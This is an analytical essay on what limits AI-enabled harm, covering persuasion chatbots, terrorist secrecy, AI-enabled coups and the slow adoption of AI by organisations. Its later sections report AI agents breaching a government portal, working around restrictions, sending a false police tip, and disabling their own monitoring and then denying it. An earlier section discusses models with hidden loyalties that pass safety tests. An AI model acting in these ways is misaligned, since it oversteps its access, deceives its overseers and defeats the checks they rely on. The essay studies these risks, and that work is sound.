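In an invented example, a campaign reaches 20% of voters, and 2% of those start a conversation with its chatbot. If each conversation moves the voter's opinion by 10 points and 40% of that effect lasts, average opinion moves by 0.2 × 0.02 × 10 × 0.4 = 0.016 points. A chatbot twice as persuasive would raise that to 0.032. If half the people reached were willing to talk, the original chatbot would move average opinion by 0.4 points, 25 times as much. The main limit here is how few people are willing to talk, and better arguments cannot make up for that.

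The calculation assumes that the people who talk are as easy to persuade as paid participants. They may be harder to persuade, because people who volunteer for a political argument often already hold firm views.

### AI personas and communities

An AI-run account could avoid having to recruit listeners by joining existing conversations. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) describes how groups of AI personas might do this. Each persona would keep a stable identity and remember its past conversations. It could spend months in an online community discussing football or childcare before it mentioned politics. The personas would coordinate, test which messages worked and adjust. When many apparently unconnected people agree, their opinion looks popular, and this may persuade readers who wouldn't be persuaded by any single argument.

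A network of AI-run accounts would ease two constraints at once, since patient conversation gives an account both credibility and an audience. Human propagandists could always hold such conversations, but each could maintain only a few identities. The network's operators would still have to get past platforms' checks on new accounts, and people may grow warier of friendly strangers, as some romance scammers say their targets have.

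Researchers at the University of Zurich came close to a field test on Reddit's ChangeMyView forum, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Over several months up to early 2025, their AI accounts posted about 1,700 comments, sometimes posing as people such as a trauma counsellor. Users awarded them more than 100 "deltas", the forum's mark for a comment that changed someone's view. In a draft, the researchers reported that the AI's success rate was three to six times that of human users. They never formally published the results, because moderators and users objected that nobody had asked for their consent.

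The moderators learned of the accounts only when the researchers told them. Nobody had paid the forum's users to listen, which answers one objection to the survey experiments. But people come to this forum to have their opinions challenged, so it is among the easiest places to find a willing audience. The accounts also worked separately, so the experiment did not test whether a coordinated group is more persuasive.

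Platforms can also use AI. For *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders*, Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues (2026) held workshops with 43 online safety specialists, including some who work on elections. The specialists expected, based on judgement rather than measurement, that AI-enabled attacks would outpace existing defences at first and that better automated defences would follow.

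### People who ask chatbots about politics

A chatbot that people already use can reach them without a campaign. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) surveyed British adults after the 2024 general election and estimated that 13% of eligible voters had used a chatbot for information relevant to their vote. In their experiments, chatbots improved people's knowledge about as much as a web search did, so using them this way is not harmful in itself.

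The company that runs a chatbot has most of the power to reach the public through it. Its engineers can change how persuasive the chatbot is, perhaps without intending to. In Hackenburg and colleagues' third experiment, two versions of GPT-4o whose only difference was their later training differed by 3.5 points in persuasiveness. A company, or a government with power over it, could therefore influence users who had never agreed to hear a political argument.

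An outsider has to work indirectly, for example by filling the web with pages that a chatbot might cite. The pro-Russian Pravda network publishes huge numbers of articles that few people read, and some researchers suspect that chatbots are the intended audience. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov and colleagues (2025) found a rate of only 5% across four chatbots. They concluded that the problem arose mainly on obscure subjects, where the chatbots had few reliable pages to draw on. If they are right, this method works mostly on questions that few people ask.

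### Measuring effects on a whole electorate

Evidence from real campaigns so far mostly concerns output. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack and colleagues (2025) studied a website with ties to Russia that began using AI to rewrite articles in 2023. The site then published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and survey respondents found them as persuasive and credible as its earlier ones. The researchers did not measure whether the site changed opinion among the wider public.

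There is still no direct evidence that AI persuasion has shifted opinion across an electorate, but such a shift would be hard to detect. An ordinary poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three percentage points, while half a point can decide a close race. To detect a half-point change in vote share reliably, researchers would need to randomly assign voters to two groups of about 160,000 each, expose one group to the AI campaign, and then find out how everyone voted. Public records in the United States show who voted but not for whom, so the researchers would have to get more than 300,000 people to answer a survey.

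## Motive, secrecy and the need for accomplices

The deadliest terrorist attacks have needed many people. Nineteen hijackers with a wider support network killed almost 3,000 people on 11 September 2001, and several thousand attackers killed about 1,200 in Israel on 7 October 2023. Lone attackers have killed fewer. A truck driver killed 86 people in Nice in 2016, and a Germanwings co-pilot killed 149 by deliberately crashing his airliner in 2015.

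Accomplices provide labour, but they may also refuse, quarrel, make mistakes or inform on the attacker. An attacker who could use AI instead would get the labour without most of those risks.

### Control and secrecy in terrorist groups

In *The Business Habits of Highly Effective Terrorists* (2013), the political scientist Jacob Shapiro explains why managing their members makes terrorist leaders easier to catch. A large plot needs coordination, and recruits who are drawn to violence are often bad at following orders. Leaders therefore demand reports, keep accounts and send instructions, all of which intelligence agencies can intercept. Members of Italy's Red Brigades recalled spending more time accounting for their activities than training or preparing attacks.

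Marone (2014), in a review of Shapiro's book *The Terrorist's Dilemma*, distinguishes two trade-offs. As a group becomes more secretive, it uses money less efficiently and has less control over whom its members attack. How severe both trade-offs are depends on how far members' aims differ from their leaders', how carefully the group must choose its victims, how unsure members are about which attacks help the cause, and how hard the authorities are looking.

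The quarrels can be petty. *Moral Hazard, Discipline, and the Management of Terrorist Organizations* (Shapiro and Siegel, 2012) quotes a complaint from al-Qaeda's military commander to an explosives expert, who had received 75,000 rupees for a family trip, spent 40,000 on tickets and kept the rest. Such records can be very damaging. In 1986, French police found a cache of the Basque group ETA's papers in a chair factory, and French and Spanish police used them to plan a series of raids. A year later, French police caught an ETA leader carrying a chart of the organisation.

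To find out how common such problems are, Shapiro and Siegel read 90 memoirs by members of terrorist groups. Fifty-seven described serious conflicts of interest between leaders and members, and 25 mentioned monitoring or record-keeping that made the group less secure. The true figures may be higher, because memoir writers tend to leave out administrative work. But the sample contains few Islamists, and it is more informative about groups that lasted than about plots that collapsed early.

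Leaders can't easily dismiss unreliable members, because few people are willing to join and each new recruit might be an informer. Shapiro argues that the people who handle money tend to be less committed than the fighters, because their job is less dangerous. Shapiro and Siegel use this in *Underfunding in Terrorist Organizations* to explain why attackers are often short of cash even when their organisation seems rich. Middlemen skim the funds, and leaders cannot audit them without taking risks.

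Bookkeeping, scheduling and moving money are among the easiest jobs to give to AI. A group could use software to replace its least committed members first, which would reduce the risk of theft but still leave records for police to find. The Provisional IRA provides a partial precedent for escaping the trade-off between security and control. Between 1976 and 1979, it reorganised into small cells and became more secure without losing much control. Shapiro attributes this to "new organizational technology" and considers such innovations rare. Marone asks whether the trade-off is less rigid than Shapiro believes, a question that AI makes more important.

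Shapiro predicted in 2013 that terrorist groups would never be more than a "tolerable nuisance" while security agencies stayed vigilant. The next year, Islamic State captured the Iraqi city of Mosul. According to Social Science Space's *Book Review* (2015), Shapiro had already made an exception for the attacks of 11 September, because al-Qaeda then had a safe haven in Afghanistan that he thought later groups would lack. Islamic State and Hamas also fit this exception because they controlled territory, but the exceptions now include the worst attacks. The IRA and ETA had no such territory and still killed more than 2,000 people between them over several decades. Internal problems seem to limit the scale of a hunted group's violence much more than its ability to kill at all.

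### A simple leak model

Suppose each member of a plot has the same chance p of exposing it in a year, whether by talking, defecting or making a mistake. If these chances are independent, the probability that N people expose the plot within t years is:

P(exposure) = 1 − (1 − p)^(N×t)

With p at 2%, a figure chosen only for illustration, the results are:

| Number of people | Three months | One year | Three years |
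|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | 33% | 70% |
| 4 | 2% | 8% | 22% |
| 1 | 0.5% | 2% | 6% |

A plot's risk of exposure depends on the number of people involved multiplied by the time it takes, so AI can reduce that risk by shortening the plot as well as by replacing its members. Twenty people who finish in three months run about the same risk as four who take a year.

The real value of p is very uncertain. The physicist David Robert Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, estimated it from three American scandals that insiders exposed: the National Security Agency's mass surveillance, the Tuskegee study that left men with syphilis untreated, and faulty forensic work at the FBI. His estimates range from about 4 to 250 in a million per person per year. Even at the highest rate, a group of 20 people would have a 0.5% chance of exposure in a year.

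Grimes meant these figures as lower limits. He counted all 30,000 employees of the National Security Agency, for example, though far fewer would have known about the programme. For the FBI he counted 500 people. If only the 28 hair analysts at the centre of the scandal had known, the same method would give a rate of about 0.4%, some 18 times higher. He also left out exposure by outsiders, which is a much greater danger for a terrorist than for a civil servant. But he could study only secrets that came out, which makes secrets look harder to keep than they are.

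Plotters also differ in how likely they are to expose the plot. Suppose that 19 of the 20 each have a 1% chance of exposing it and the last one, who drinks and boasts, has a 21% chance. The average is still 2%, and the group's risk is 35%, close to the original figure. If the leader replaces the boaster with software, the risk falls to 17%. Other people keep quiet when one might expect them to talk. Michael Fortier knew that his friend Timothy McVeigh planned to bomb a federal building in Oklahoma City but warned nobody, and the bombing killed 168 people in 1995.

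Members' risks of exposure are linked, although Grimes's *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* assumes they are independent. Police who arrest one member can read that person's messages and find the others. If everyone uses the same compromised chat channel, a group of four is as exposed as a group of 20. A plotter who sees a friend arrested may also panic and confess, or become more careful.

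Exposing a plot doesn't stop it unless somebody acts on the information. *The New York Times* reported that Israeli officials obtained Hamas's plan for the October 2023 attack more than a year in advance and judged it beyond the group's abilities. A large plot may produce many warnings that look like boasting or fantasy until it is carried out.

Even without AI, an organiser can reduce the number of people who know the secret by hiring strangers for tasks whose purpose they do not understand. A plotter who replaces a trusted friend with a commercial chatbot may become easier to catch, because the company that hosts it can monitor what users ask and report them. An open-weight model on the plotter's own computer does not carry that risk.

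### Ability and motive

A lone attacker has no accomplices to worry about but still needs a motive. In 2000, the computer scientist Bill Joy warned in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* that new technologies would let individuals cause mass destruction, because these technologies would not require rare materials or large facilities. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, builds on this in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, arguing that ability and motive may be negatively correlated. Someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate, a disciplined personality, a promising career and a lot to lose, and few such people want to commit mass murder. Amodei fears that AI will give the same ability to a "disturbed loner" who does want to.

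The record seems to support him. According to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedicine every year, yet biological attacks are extremely rare. However, they would also be extremely rare if biologists were as violent as everyone else. Roughly six Americans a year have recently committed a mass shooting in a public place, on a strict definition. Twenty-five years of doctorates would produce at most 250,000 biologists. At the same per-person rate, one of them would attempt something comparable about every 220 years.

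The rarity of attacks by biologists is poor evidence that they are less likely than other people to want to kill strangers in large numbers, because it may only reflect how few people of any kind want to. Amodei's warning does not depend on such a difference. Untrained people so far outnumber biologists that giving them the same ability would add many potential attackers even if training were unrelated to motive. If biologists are less likely to have the motive, the increase would be larger still.

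Several people with both skill and intent have passed through the long training that is supposed to filter them out. Bruce Ivins, whom the FBI held responsible for the anthrax letters of 2001, had worked for the US Army for about 20 years. He killed himself in 2008, before the case reached trial, and a scientific review later found that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from. The Germanwings co-pilot who deliberately crashed his plane had qualified to fly airliners. An official inquiry estimated that Harold Shipman, a British doctor, murdered about 250 of his patients. None of them needed AI or accomplices, because their jobs gave them access.

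Someone with a stable career can become unstable later, or acquire a motive from a group. Ikuo Hayashi was an established heart surgeon before he joined Aum Shinrikyo and released sarin on a Tokyo train. Diego Gambetta and Steffen Hertog found in *Engineers of Jihad* (2016) that engineers are heavily overrepresented among violent Islamists. Amodei acknowledges that many terrorists are "at least relatively well-educated", in a passage quoted by Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). He treats terrorists as a group as an exception, and still thinks that most individual attackers are disturbed and unskilled. The link between ability and motive therefore looks weak and depends on the kind of attacker. Most of the biosecurity experts whom Transformer interviewed worried more about sophisticated actors than about novices. If they are right, the most dangerous use of AI may be to help a skilled person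 who already has a motive.

### What lone attackers choose

A person who wants to kill and could carry out a biological attack may still prefer a different weapon. Amodei calls this the best objection to his argument. Such an attack could infect the attacker, would be hard to aim at particular people and might take months of patient work. It also doesn't fit the military fantasies of many violent men. Transformer asks whether the typical American mass shooter, a man in his thirties with no special expertise, would choose a pathogen over a gun.

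Attackers with medical or technical training also often choose simple methods that don't require it. In 2007, a doctor and an engineer drove a car loaded with gas canisters into Glasgow Airport after their car bombs in London had failed to go off. Only the engineer died. In December 2024, a psychiatrist drove a rented car into a Christmas market in Magdeburg, Germany, killing six people. These cases suggest that AI could make a complicated attack much easier without making it a common choice.

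But attackers copy one another, so preferences can change. Vehicle attacks became much more common in Europe after the one in Nice, although trucks had been available all along. A few untrained people have already chosen biological poisons. In 2018, German police arrested a man in Cologne who had made ricin for an Islamist attack, and a court later sentenced him to ten years in prison.

Amodei considers the lack of interest a "very flimsy protection". He doesn't expect an immediate wave of attacks once they become possible, but he thinks that among millions of people over several years, somebody will eventually try. He adds that ideological terrorists, unlike most disturbed loners, often prepare for a long time. His argument is sound about the worst case but weaker as a forecast of how many attacks there will be, since nobody knows how many people would choose such a weapon if it were easy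 to make. Lack of motive probably makes attacks much rarer, but it doesn't limit the harm from any that occur.

### Soldiers and officials who refuse

The three secrets Grimes studied all belonged to government bodies, and each came out because an insider objected to what colleagues were doing. Governments that break the law need many more accomplices than terrorists do, and these accomplices have sometimes stopped them. During the Soviet coup of August 1991, officers of an elite KGB unit declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, soldiers entered the parliament but did not prevent its members from voting to lift it. A special forces commander later testified that he had not carried out an order to drag the members out.

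Civilian officials can refuse too. In January 2021, President Trump asked Georgia's secretary of state to "find" 11,780 votes, enough to reverse his defeat in the state, and the secretary of state declined. Many such officials handle an election result, so someone who wants to change it illegally has to persuade or replace a lot of them.

Refusal by accomplices does not reliably prevent harm. In 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. His superiors replaced him, and the army killed hundreds of people or more. In *Seizing Power* (2014), a study of coups, Naunihal Singh argues that soldiers mostly try to end up on the winning side because they want to avoid fighting one another. On this account, a refusal matters most when other soldiers hear of it and start to expect the coup to fail. If a general refuses in private, his superiors can dismiss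 him without other soldiers finding out.

### Coups with an AI workforce

AI could remove the need for these people's consent. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the Forethought institute, begins a podcast interview, AXRP's *46* (2025), by describing how people stage coups without AI. *AI-enabled coups* (2025), his paper with Finnveden and Hadshar, describes three ways AI more capable than humans could change this.

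A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only the head of state. The head of an AI company could secretly build loyalty into systems that others then use, including military robots that pass every safety test and later turn on the government. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to plan, persuade, hack and design weapons until nobody could resist them. In each case, one person or a small group could do what once required thousands of willing helpers. Davidson and colleagues think this could happen even in an established democracy.

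The danger may arise before AI has replaced every accomplice. Suppose that an army has 100,000 soldiers, of whom 2% would obey any order. If a coup needs 20,000 soldiers, those 2,000 loyalists are too few, but they would be enough if drones and automated surveillance let 2,000 people do the same job. A leader would then only need to identify the loyalists, which AI could also help with.

AI soldiers would also be more likely than human ones to all make the same decision. If 1,000 soldiers each have a 5% chance of refusing an illegal order, about 50 will probably refuse, and others may follow. If copies of a single model control 1,000 machines, they will probably all refuse or all obey. This could protect the public, because a model that reliably refused to take part in a coup would be a stronger barrier than a divided army. Davidson and colleagues recommend building rules against assisting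 coups into AI systems, but this protection would depend on who can change the model's training or instructions.

One objection is that physical force still needs people to guard buildings, make arrests, and fuel and repair the machines. Ukraine's attack on Russian air bases used a separate pilot for each of its 117 drones, and general-purpose robots still struggle with household chores. No government today has the robots to replace these people. This is a strong objection to the idea that such a coup is close, but Davidson and colleagues are writing about more capable AI, which might help to design and build those robots. Some illegal seizures of power also begin without military force. For example, an official can change a vote count without robots, and so could software that had taken over that official's job.

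Would-be dictators would also have to trust their AI. A LessWrong commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argued that they couldn't easily use people to control the AI while it was seizing power for them. An AI with its own aims could then take power for itself. This risk should deter a cautious plotter, but a reckless one might go ahead anyway, and the result might be worse than an ordinary coup.

The other main objection is that institutions can limit who commands AI systems. Davidson and colleagues themselves propose many such limits. Governments could buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that no single company or official controls all of it. Auditors could look for hidden loyalties, and AI companies could give several bodies access to their most capable models. Rules like these would restore the need for accomplices. Airlines took a similar approach after the Germanwings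 crash by requiring two people in the cockpit at all times.

A government may, however, see the same limits as a threat to its authority. *Five Things* (2026), a biodefence newsletter, reported that Google agreed in 2026 to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models for "any lawful governmental purpose", with the government able to override safety settings. More than 560 Google DeepMind employees signed a letter of protest. Anthropic had refused to drop its limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A supplier that can stop its AI from obeying unlawful orders can also block lawful ones, so any government that wants this check has to accept some loss of control over its weapons.

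## Slow adoption as a limit on accidents

AI can also do harm that nobody intends, as when a program recommends the wrong drug or deletes a company's records. A lack of skill, money or helpers may hold attackers back, but a hospital has all three, so the main brake on accidents there is how long the hospital takes to trust a new technology with important work.

### From invention to everyday use

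In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor divide this delay into four stages that move at different speeds. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns them into products. Adoption is the decision to use a product. Diffusion is the product's spread through society, and it is slow because people have to change how they work. For example, electric power barely showed up in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station. Factory owners gained little from it until they rearranged their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

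Generative AI seems to be spreading faster than personal computers did. About 40% of American adults had used it within two years of the first mass-market product, while personal computers took three years to reach 20%. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a computer cost far more, and that the comparison doesn't account for how many hours people spend using each.

In "AI as Normal Technology," Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes can do serious harm, because developers there cannot learn by unlimited trial and error. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, mastered chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software allowed more driving and more driving produced better data. But this process took over two decades because each expansion had to be safe enough for real roads.

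Narayanan and Kapoor's essay discusses a tool from the software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) found that the tool missed two-thirds of cases at one university hospital. Hundreds of American hospitals were already using it. Narayanan and Kapoor treat such failures as a reason for caution, but this one also shows that a safety-critical field can adopt a product before outsiders have tested it properly.

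Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to give companies enough reason to guard against most accidents, with safety regulation filling the gaps. They point out that Waymo, the most cautious of the main self-driving companies, also became the most successful, while the more aggressive Cruise lost its licence and fell behind. They admit that regulation would be harder if organisations adopted AI too quickly for regulators to intervene in time. As of April 2025, they had seen no example of such rapid adoption in consequential work.

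### The 2026 restatement

The original essay predicted that AI would take decades to transform the economy and society. Kapoor and Narayanan restated their position with Rishi Bommasani in November 2026, as they launched a research organisation, STABL. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) still argues that the pace will depend more on human and organisational change than on progress in AI's capabilities, but the four theses that sum up this view don't include a number of years.

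They also concede that AI will probably keep improving quickly and that very capable models will probably remain widely available. They take seriously the possibility of "recursive self-improvement", in which AI automates AI research. Their main reservation is that AI has advanced much faster on tasks with easily checked answers than on open-ended ones. When they had leading agents write research papers, expert reviewers firmly rejected the results.

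Kapoor and colleagues criticise people who identify a bottleneck and stop there. If clinical trials limit how soon AI can deliver new drugs, they ask whether the trials could be faster. Removing bottlenecks is a problem for anyone who relies on slow adoption for safety, because the same delay may hold back both benefits and accidents. A trial that takes years also keeps a dangerous drug away from everyone except volunteers. Kapoor and colleagues propose investing in resilience, society's ability to absorb failures and recover from them, which they call the most neglected defence against AI risks.

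The LessWrong post *ai is not normal technology* argues that AI would not be a normal technology just because its effects were gradual at first. That is a fair objection to using electricity as a guide to the next 30 years. For near-term accidents, it matters more whether organisations still control how much work they hand over to AI.

### More code than finished software

Software is a good place to check, because programmers adopted AI early and each step of their work leaves a record. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who took up AI tools with a similarly active one from a year earlier. The gains shrank at nearly every step towards a finished product:

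| What developers produced | Output with all AI tools, relative to none |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (published versions) | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues also found that new apps had become more common overall across four app marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not increased in any of them.

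The explanation they favour is that people still have to review the code and launch the product, and extra code is a poor substitute for that effort. They estimate an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25 between the two, where zero would mean that one cannot replace the other at all. If both inputs have equal weight (an assumption made here for simplicity), that estimate gives

output = (½ × A⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

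where A is the AI-assisted work, H is the human effort, and both start at 1. Doubling A raises output by 21%. Even unlimited A raises it by only 26%, while doubling both inputs doubles it. As with Amdahl's law, most of the possible gain comes early.

Slow release and adoption also limit accidents, because software that is unreleased or has no users can harm few people. But the study does not cover software that companies build for their own use, where a fault could shut down a warehouse or stop a payroll.

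*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is based on one company's internal records, covering 802 developers. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of accepted code changes per engineer within a year. Although the company encouraged experiments and set no limit on spending on AI tools, it took until the tenth month to approach the target. The announcement changed little. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they first used AI, then kept growing with further use. In code repositories created before 2022, the average gain was about 12% and not statistically significant, compared with 44% in newer ones.

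People who have changed their habits may be unwilling to change back. METR (2026) ran a new experiment on how much AI speeds up programmers, and concluded that the speedup was probably larger than before. It could not measure the speedup reliably, partly because more developers refused to join a study that would make them do some of their work without AI. An organisation may therefore find it easier to delay adoption than to reverse it after an accident.

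AI companies have the best tools and strong reasons to use them, so they should be the first to do without people. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), AI was writing most of Google DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, while the other 12% or so did not. The lab reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. The next month its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both can be true if AI does more of the work while people still direct it. The 88% figure also overstates human control, because it includes changes to which a person contributed very little.

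### Why slow benefits need not mean slow harms

A benefit usually requires several steps to go right, while an accident can happen at any one of them. A hospital that connects an AI system to its patient records immediately risks leaking them, but the system will not improve care until the hospital has also trained its staff and changed its routines. An organisation that is halfway through adopting AI may therefore have taken on most of the risk and seen little of the benefit.

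Averages also hide careless adopters. Suppose 990 of 1,000 firms refuse to let an AI agent control their payments, and the other ten allow it with no safeguards. Adoption is 1% and economists would see no change in productivity, but any of the ten could lose all the money in its accounts.

Refusing to adopt AI doesn't protect anyone from other people's agents, and it may leave an organisation without AI for its own defence. Risks can also arise before a product launches. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor hold that benefits and risks arise when AI is deployed, not when it is developed, but a developer that connects an unfinished model to the internet for a test exposes the public to it before any customer has decided to use it.

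### A freeway ban and an acne clinic

Institutions can slow a system down even after it is in use. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a stretch closed for construction and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries, and paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. Its cars kept giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026).

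The authorities could act quickly because the failure was visible, a single company was responsible, and that company needed the state's permission. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly contrast transport, where people can usually trace harm to a product, with social media, where researchers still argue about causes.

The ban may make passengers who switch to ordinary cars less safe, since Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles found 82% fewer injury crashes than among comparable human drivers. Kapoor and colleagues use resistance to self-driving cars as an example of how protecting the status quo can hold back progress. But crash rates don't measure whether a car stops at a police roadblock. By the end of the month Waymo had issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet, as Carscoops reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (November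 2026).

In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health prescribes acne treatment without a doctor's visit. The pilot had safeguards from the start, which Becker's Hospital Review describes in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (October 2026). The system can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. A physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, then reviews decisions after the fact up to the 500th patient, and after that checks a weekly sample.

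This arrangement is good at catching common faults. If the AI made a serious mistake with one patient in 100, the chance of at least one such mistake would be 63% among the first 100 patients and 99% among the first 500. A mistake that affects one patient in 10,000 would have only a 5% chance of appearing by the 500th. Rare faults will therefore mostly emerge later, when physicians see only a sample. The short list of treatments matters more for these faults, because it limits the harm an unnoticed mistake can do. Regulators who copied the 100 and 500 thresholds for more dangerous drugs would get much less protection.

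### Agents that acted before oversight was ready

Some AI agents reached outside systems without going through such careful stages. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026).

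Anthropic described similar problems in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026). Its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam. Anthropic took two months to detect and report the incident, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026).

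These incidents are a problem for the argument from slow adoption. However cautious the Australian government was about using AI, its caution could not keep out an agent that someone else was running. Anthropic's cases happened during tests and internal work, so waiting for a finished product would not have prevented them either. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that a test on the live internet is a form of deployment and that their recommendations apply to it, including "least privilege", the rule that a system should have only the access its task requires. Anthropic later moved in that direction by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

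The known damage was small, which supports the view that ordinary institutions can absorb many AI failures. The delays are more worrying, because agents can repeat a mistake far more often than people before anyone notices. Suppose a person and an agent each make one harmful mistake per 100,000 actions. A person who takes 100 actions a day makes one about every three years. A thousand agents that each take 1,000 actions a day make ten mistakes a day. If their developer needs two months to notice, it will find about 600 mistakes instead of one. Faster detection would therefore do as much good as better agents, and a company could start improving it without waiting for a new model.

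Agents can also interfere with detection. OpenAI described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026). One of the agents then falsely denied it. OpenAI said the cause might be harmless over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation. Whatever the cause, a company that relies on monitoring to catch an agent's mistakes has to make sure the agent can't tamper with it.

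### Reviewers who approve more than they can read

Software development has a bottleneck because people insist on checking the code. If they check less carefully, code gets through faster and the checks do less to prevent accidents, even if the official procedure stays the same. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves warn that when a person must approve every AI action, they tend to become a "rubber stamp", or the company loses out to a less careful competitor.

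He et al. documented a similar pattern at one company. Hiring and higher output per person raised the number of code changes to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the company had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each had about twice as many changes to review. The share of changes reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%. AI reviewers filled the gap, and their coverage rose from about 19% to about 84%. The typical human reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without any comment.

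The shift was larger than those percentages suggest, because the total number of changes also grew. For every 100 changes the company used to make, it now makes 310. The number with no human review rose ninefold, from 11 to about 99, and the number with no written comment from a human reviewer rose about fourfold, from 61 to 245.

So far there is no sign that quality collapsed. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But more changes at the same error rate mean more errors, and the number of reversals per developer rose, though more slowly than the number of changes. Reversals also reveal only the faults that somebody notices fairly soon, so a security hole that nobody exploits for two years would not appear in the data.

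The company was unusually keen on AI, so its experience may not be typical, but data from elsewhere show a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI, and the rate for AI-assisted changes was typically about eight percentage points lower. That gap disappears once the analysis adjusts for how much each contributor submits, which suggests that a few prolific people account for it. Among developers who run fleets of agents, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Heavy automation seems to reduce review much more than occasional use does.

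AI can also help reviewers. In a survey of developers, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that 79% used AI to understand proposed changes or to guide their review. But the developers who used AI for review still had a lot to review, and interviews suggested that many had turned to it because they were already overloaded. He and colleagues suggest that companies set targets for how much people review and how thoroughly, and decide in advance which changes can go through without human review. These rules can differ by system, for example between a payment system and an internal lunch menu.

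### The same fault in many places

Slow adoption limits accidents partly because organisations adopt different products at different times, so later adopters can learn from earlier adopters' mistakes. This protection weakens when many organisations rely on the same few AI models, because one fault can affect them all at once, even if each chose its software carefully. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks on the same day.

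A hypothetical example shows why failures of a widely shared AI model are hard to foresee. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each have a 1% chance of a serious AI failure in any year. If they use unrelated systems, about ten will fail every year, and regulators will soon learn what goes wrong. If they all use one model, and there is a 1% chance each year that a fault in it affects every hospital, the average is still ten failures a year. But most years will have none, and about one year in 100 all 1,000 hospitals will fail at once, so none will be able to send its patients to a neighbour. There is a 90% chance that the first ten years will pass without a failure, which would persuade many people that the system was safe.

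Buying AI models from several companies may help less than it seems. Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that when two models both got a question wrong on one set of tests, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Shared errors also matter when one model reviews code written by another. In a hypothetical batch of 1,000 AI-written changes, 20 contain a serious fault, and the AI reviewer misses a quarter of the faults it checks for. If its misses are unrelated to the writer's mistakes, five faults get through. If the two models share a blind spot that covers half the faults, the reviewer misses all ten of those and a quarter of the rest, so 12 or 13 get through. A company that counts the two models as separate safeguards could have much less protection than it thinks.

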